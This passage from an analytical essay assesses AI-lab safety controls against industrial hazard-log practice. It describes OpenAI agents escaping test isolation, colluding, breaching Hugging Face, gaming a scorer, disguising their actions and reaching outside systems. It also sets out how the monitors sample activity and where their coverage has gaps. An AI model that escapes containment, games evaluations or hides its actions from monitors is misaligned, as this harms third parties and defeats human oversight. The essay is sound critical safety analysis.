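OpenAI presumably had a hazard of this kind in mind when it built an isolated environment. It lists "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity" among the risks that its controls were meant to address, but it wrote this list after the attack, so the list doesn't prove that anyone had recorded the hazard beforehand.

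Isolation was the control for these tests, and it had to make up for the safeguards that OpenAI left out. OpenAI ran the tests without the filters, instructions and automatic reviews that it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Similarly, an operator that bypasses the trip on V-101 for a test needs other protection until the trip is back in service. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its commercial coding product, which it had left out of the tests, could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier level.

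OpenAI has not published a standard for how strong the isolation had to be. It says the controls balanced security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time, and that the rules varied between workloads. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the environment fell below its specification or the specification was too weak for models that are good at hacking.

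#### The warnings

The third question, about the control's present status, exposes the clearest failure. OpenAI had several signs that the isolation was not holding.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Similar activity continued in June |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cyber test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
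| 5 July | Another alert led staff to an internal service that agents had taken over | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A third alert pointed to unusual activity linked to a cyber test | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. It adds that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not realize how significant the agents' messages were while handling the July outage.

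For V-101, a failed test reopens entry H-14, and the shift manager keeps the vessel shut down until the trip passes again. The equivalent on 7 July would have been to test the whole environment against the same capable agents. OpenAI had repaired specific weaknesses, but agents reached the internet again early on 8 July.

OpenAI also calls the incident an "outlier scenario" involving a rare and unexpected combination of events. That is hard to reconcile with its own timeline, in which agents had been getting around the restrictions since May. The combination may have been rare, but its main parts had already occurred.

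One of those parts was the test itself. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for other ways to get a passing score. In NOPSEMA's recommended hierarchy, removing unsolvable tasks would rank above monitoring the agents because it eliminates a cause.

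#### Whether the isolation was binding

The Preparedness Framework did not clearly oblige OpenAI to keep the agents isolated. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. At the High level, the duty to guard against a misaligned model applies to large-scale internal use, and a company could argue that a test of ability is not "use", even with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI also had not published a rule requiring staff to stop a test when the isolation failed, and the on-call staff on 27 June had to use their own judgement.

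### What the outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another as well as from the internet, but the three investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

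The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A developer that accepts only the first explanation might concentrate on hiding the answers, which would do little to stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

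METR also found that agents had disguised some of their actions, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, an assessor needs at least one record that the agent can't alter. An AI developer's records can be unreliable even if no employee is dishonest, unlike those of the butcher in South Wales, who had to falsify his himself.

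The investigation had limits, most of which METR disclosed. OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It used AI agents for much of the analysis and called them "often-unreliable". It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

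The most important limit is that METR did not examine OpenAI's planned remedies. It also did not see or verify OpenAI's own report before publication. METR's findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did in July, but they provide no evidence about whether the replacement controls work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar incidents.

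### What OpenAI's response times measure

OpenAI has since published several figures for how quickly it can detect or stop a dangerous agent. Readers can't compare them directly because the measurements start and end at different points.

#### The replay of the July incident

OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running in the July tests. In August, OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it had considered riskier. It later replayed the recorded behaviour with its expanded monitoring switched on. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, as The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports.

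The starting point for OpenAI's figure of "more than 30 hours" of warning is unclear. OpenAI's August timeline puts the first successful connection to an outside site at 00:06 on 8 July and the first disclosure of data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July, so an alert half an hour after that connection would have given about 76 hours' warning. "More than 30 hours" is still true, but OpenAI seems to have counted from a later event, perhaps on the night of 9 July, when an agent broke out of its own sandbox and then reached the internet. If so, the current monitors may have taken nearly two days to raise an alert after the first connection. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the times it used.

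A replay is also an easier test than a new incident, because the people who improved the monitors already knew what the monitors had missed. OpenAI had relied on similar evidence before. It replayed a small set of earlier cases and judged that the misaligned actions its new monitor missed were all low-severity. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* points out that nobody has published an independent validation of the July replay.

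#### The September breach

On 20 September, an agent in a training run contacted a public chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Several news reports give only these two figures, which make the response look fast.

The training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה* reports that a mechanism that should have stopped it automatically did not work as expected, and a member of staff had to stop it by hand. The final element failed even though the detector worked, which is why NOPSEMA wants operators to include the final element in their tests.

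If the September alert concerned a critical security boundary, it fell under OpenAI's August rule, which gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. In that case, OpenAI exceeded its own limit by about two hours.

The 15-minute figure also comes from a single detection, so it does not give a detection rate. Mediafax reports that OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in a similar way, and that the monitors had rated some of them less severely than they should have. In an unrelated case, an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. The Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed any individual's personal data.

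OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models for 11 days after the September breach. Since resuming on 1 October, it has trained them on stored copies of web pages, without live internet access. Its own testing agents still found ways to escape from the virtual machines meant to contain them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI says it has fixed these flaws. It plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not specified what standard those safeguards must meet.

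#### The 35-second stop

On 9 November, OpenAI introduced a system that can cut off a research job from the model it is using. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between the decision to intervene and the cut-off. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job is still authorised. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the delay comes from storing these authorisations briefly to cope with the volume of requests, and that OpenAI hopes to reduce it to zero.

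If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests until it recovers, just as the supply valve on V-101 closes when the power fails. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this protection already applied to frontier research in November and would reach other research within days.

The limit of 35 seconds is a proper performance standard, because an engineer could issue a stop instruction, time the result and record a failure at 36 seconds. But it covers only the last step. The standard for the trip on V-101 starts when the pressure reaches 9.2 bar, so it includes detection. For an urgent alert at OpenAI, the published limits after the monitors first notice something add up to about an hour:

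30 minutes to issue the alert + 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm + 35 seconds ≈ 61 minutes

There is no published limit on how long the monitors may take to detect a breach. In September, the alert came 15 minutes after the breach. A team that then took the full 30 minutes before using Control Room would have stopped the model about 46 minutes after the breach, and staff can act sooner. Stopping it actually took more than two and a half hours.

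OpenAI announced in a post of 18 November that one scenario no longer requires a human decision. If the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet during training, the system stops the job automatically, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports. That should be much faster than waiting for a person to decide, provided the automatic stop works this time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has released no independent results for Control Room and no figures for how often it has stopped a job or acted on a false alert.

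| Published figure | What it measures | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 minutes | Escape to alert, in a replay of the July incident | One simulated result |
| 15 minutes | Breach to alert, on 20 September | One real result |
| About 2.5 hours | Detection to the end of the run, on 20 September | One real result, and a missed standard if the 30-minute rule applied |
| 30 minutes | Detection to alert | A target, because OpenAI "aims" to meet it |
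| 30 minutes | Urgent alert to pause, unless staff rule out a real breach | A performance standard, though softly worded |
| 35 seconds | Stop instruction to the end of model output | A performance standard with no independent results |
| No live internet access | Whether an agent can connect at all during frontier training | A performance standard that one escape would break |

OpenAI could turn its detection results into a standard by setting a target, such as flagging 95% of staged escapes within 15 minutes, and publishing the monitors' score every month. It may already have some of the data it needs. Diario TI describes a first layer of simple detectors that pass suspicious activity to more expensive reviewers, along with a random 5% of the activity they classify as harmless. If the reviewers find problems in that 5%, OpenAI can estimate how much the detectors miss.

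The sample is a weak safety net for any single event, since 19 out of 20 events that the detectors miss would go no further. An agent that does 20 separate things that the detectors miss has a better than even chance of having at least one reviewed, if OpenAI samples them independently:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

A monitor's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and reinforcement learning run that involves a model at least as capable as Astra, but only "most" workloads for some less capable models. The July attack began in evaluations that the monitors did not cover, so an assessor should ask for a list of the remaining exceptions.

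### Failures at Anthropic and a government tester

Anthropic disclosed a different isolation failure in July 2026 and expanded its account in September. Some of its models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests because a configuration error had left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation. This summary comes from TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at a data company.

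OpenAI's agents defeated the isolation that was in place, whereas Anthropic's models did not have to defeat anything. The two failures call for different checks. Anthropic could have found its error before the test by trying to open a public web page from inside the environment. The same check would have falsely reassured OpenAI, because its environment did block direct connections. OpenAI needed a capable attacker to look for indirect connections, which its testing agents now do.

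The TechRadar article argues that an emergency shutdown power would not have prevented Anthropic's failures, or a flood of malicious software packages that researchers attributed to OpenAI agents in May. It says companies need to know exactly what each agent can access. Even if the article is right about prevention, a fast shutdown could have limited the harm at Hugging Face, where the attack lasted for days.

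Outside testers can have the same problem. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in August that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations. Readers could compare what AISI had promised with what it said it had done, although "tighter controls" is too vague for outsiders to test.

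### Whether AI safety cases would supply the missing record

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) helped bring the industrial method to AI. It starts from the premise that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts training as part of development. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, define safety cases more narrowly, as arguments that a system is acceptably safe "to deploy in a given context". They argue that developers of AI safety cases need to rethink the foundations of their approach.

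The choice between "develop" and "deploy" would have mattered in July, because OpenAI had no plans to deploy the research model. A company that wrote safety cases only for releases would not have written one for it. The "given context" also matters, because an argument that Sol is safe in OpenAI's products would not apply to the cyber tests, which lacked the filters and instructions that argument would depend on.

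OpenAI has chosen the wider scope. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November, the company also required each research job that uses agents to have an approved safety case, which Raj describes as a condition of running under Control Room. If the software enforces this condition, a researcher who forgets the safety case can't run the job.

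An approval is only as reliable as the document and the person approving it. OpenAI has described the approval requirement but has not made clear to outsiders who gives approval or what would lead to a refusal. A safety case written on 7 July might have argued that the environment was secure because staff had just repaired it. Its writers would have believed this, as the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case believed their aircraft was safe. A sceptical reviewer would have asked what evidence showed that the agents could not find another way out.

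Even a good safety case can go out of date within a day, and the main thing missing is a record of whether each safeguard is currently in place and working. This record would resemble a hazard log, in which each alert or failed test reopens an entry and someone has to justify closing it. The following entry is based on OpenAI's public statements.

| Field | Hazard: an agent in training or testing reaches outside systems |
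|---|---|
| Named controls | Isolation without live internet access during frontier training, monitoring, and Control Room |
| Required performance | No connection to the live internet, and no model output more than 35 seconds after a stop instruction. Missing: the longest acceptable time to detect an escape |
| Status | Breached on 20 September; OpenAI says it has added two independent blocks and fixed the flaws that its testing agents found. Missing: dated results of regular tests of the whole sequence, from escape to stop |
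| Response to failure | Automatic stop if a model reaches the internet during training. Missing: the test that OpenAI must pass before restarting |
| Duty | Company practice, described in posts. Missing: a clause in the framework, which OpenAI is still rewriting |

By this measure, OpenAI's record is much better than it was in July. Readers can now name the controls and test some of them, which they could not do from the framework alone. The company has also published failures it could have withheld, including faults its own agents found. The results still have gaps, and outsiders see them only when OpenAI chooses to write a post.

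Someone with regular access could fill these gaps without making sensitive details public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that evaluators from governments or licensed private organisations work inside AI companies and judge whether their controls are adequate, much as supervisors do at banks. Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* quotes several sceptics, one of whom objects that the capability measures needed to enforce limits on models are still in development. That is a serious objection to limits based on capability, but an evaluator doesn't need such measures to watch staff stage an escape, time the alert and the stop, and check the result against the published standard.
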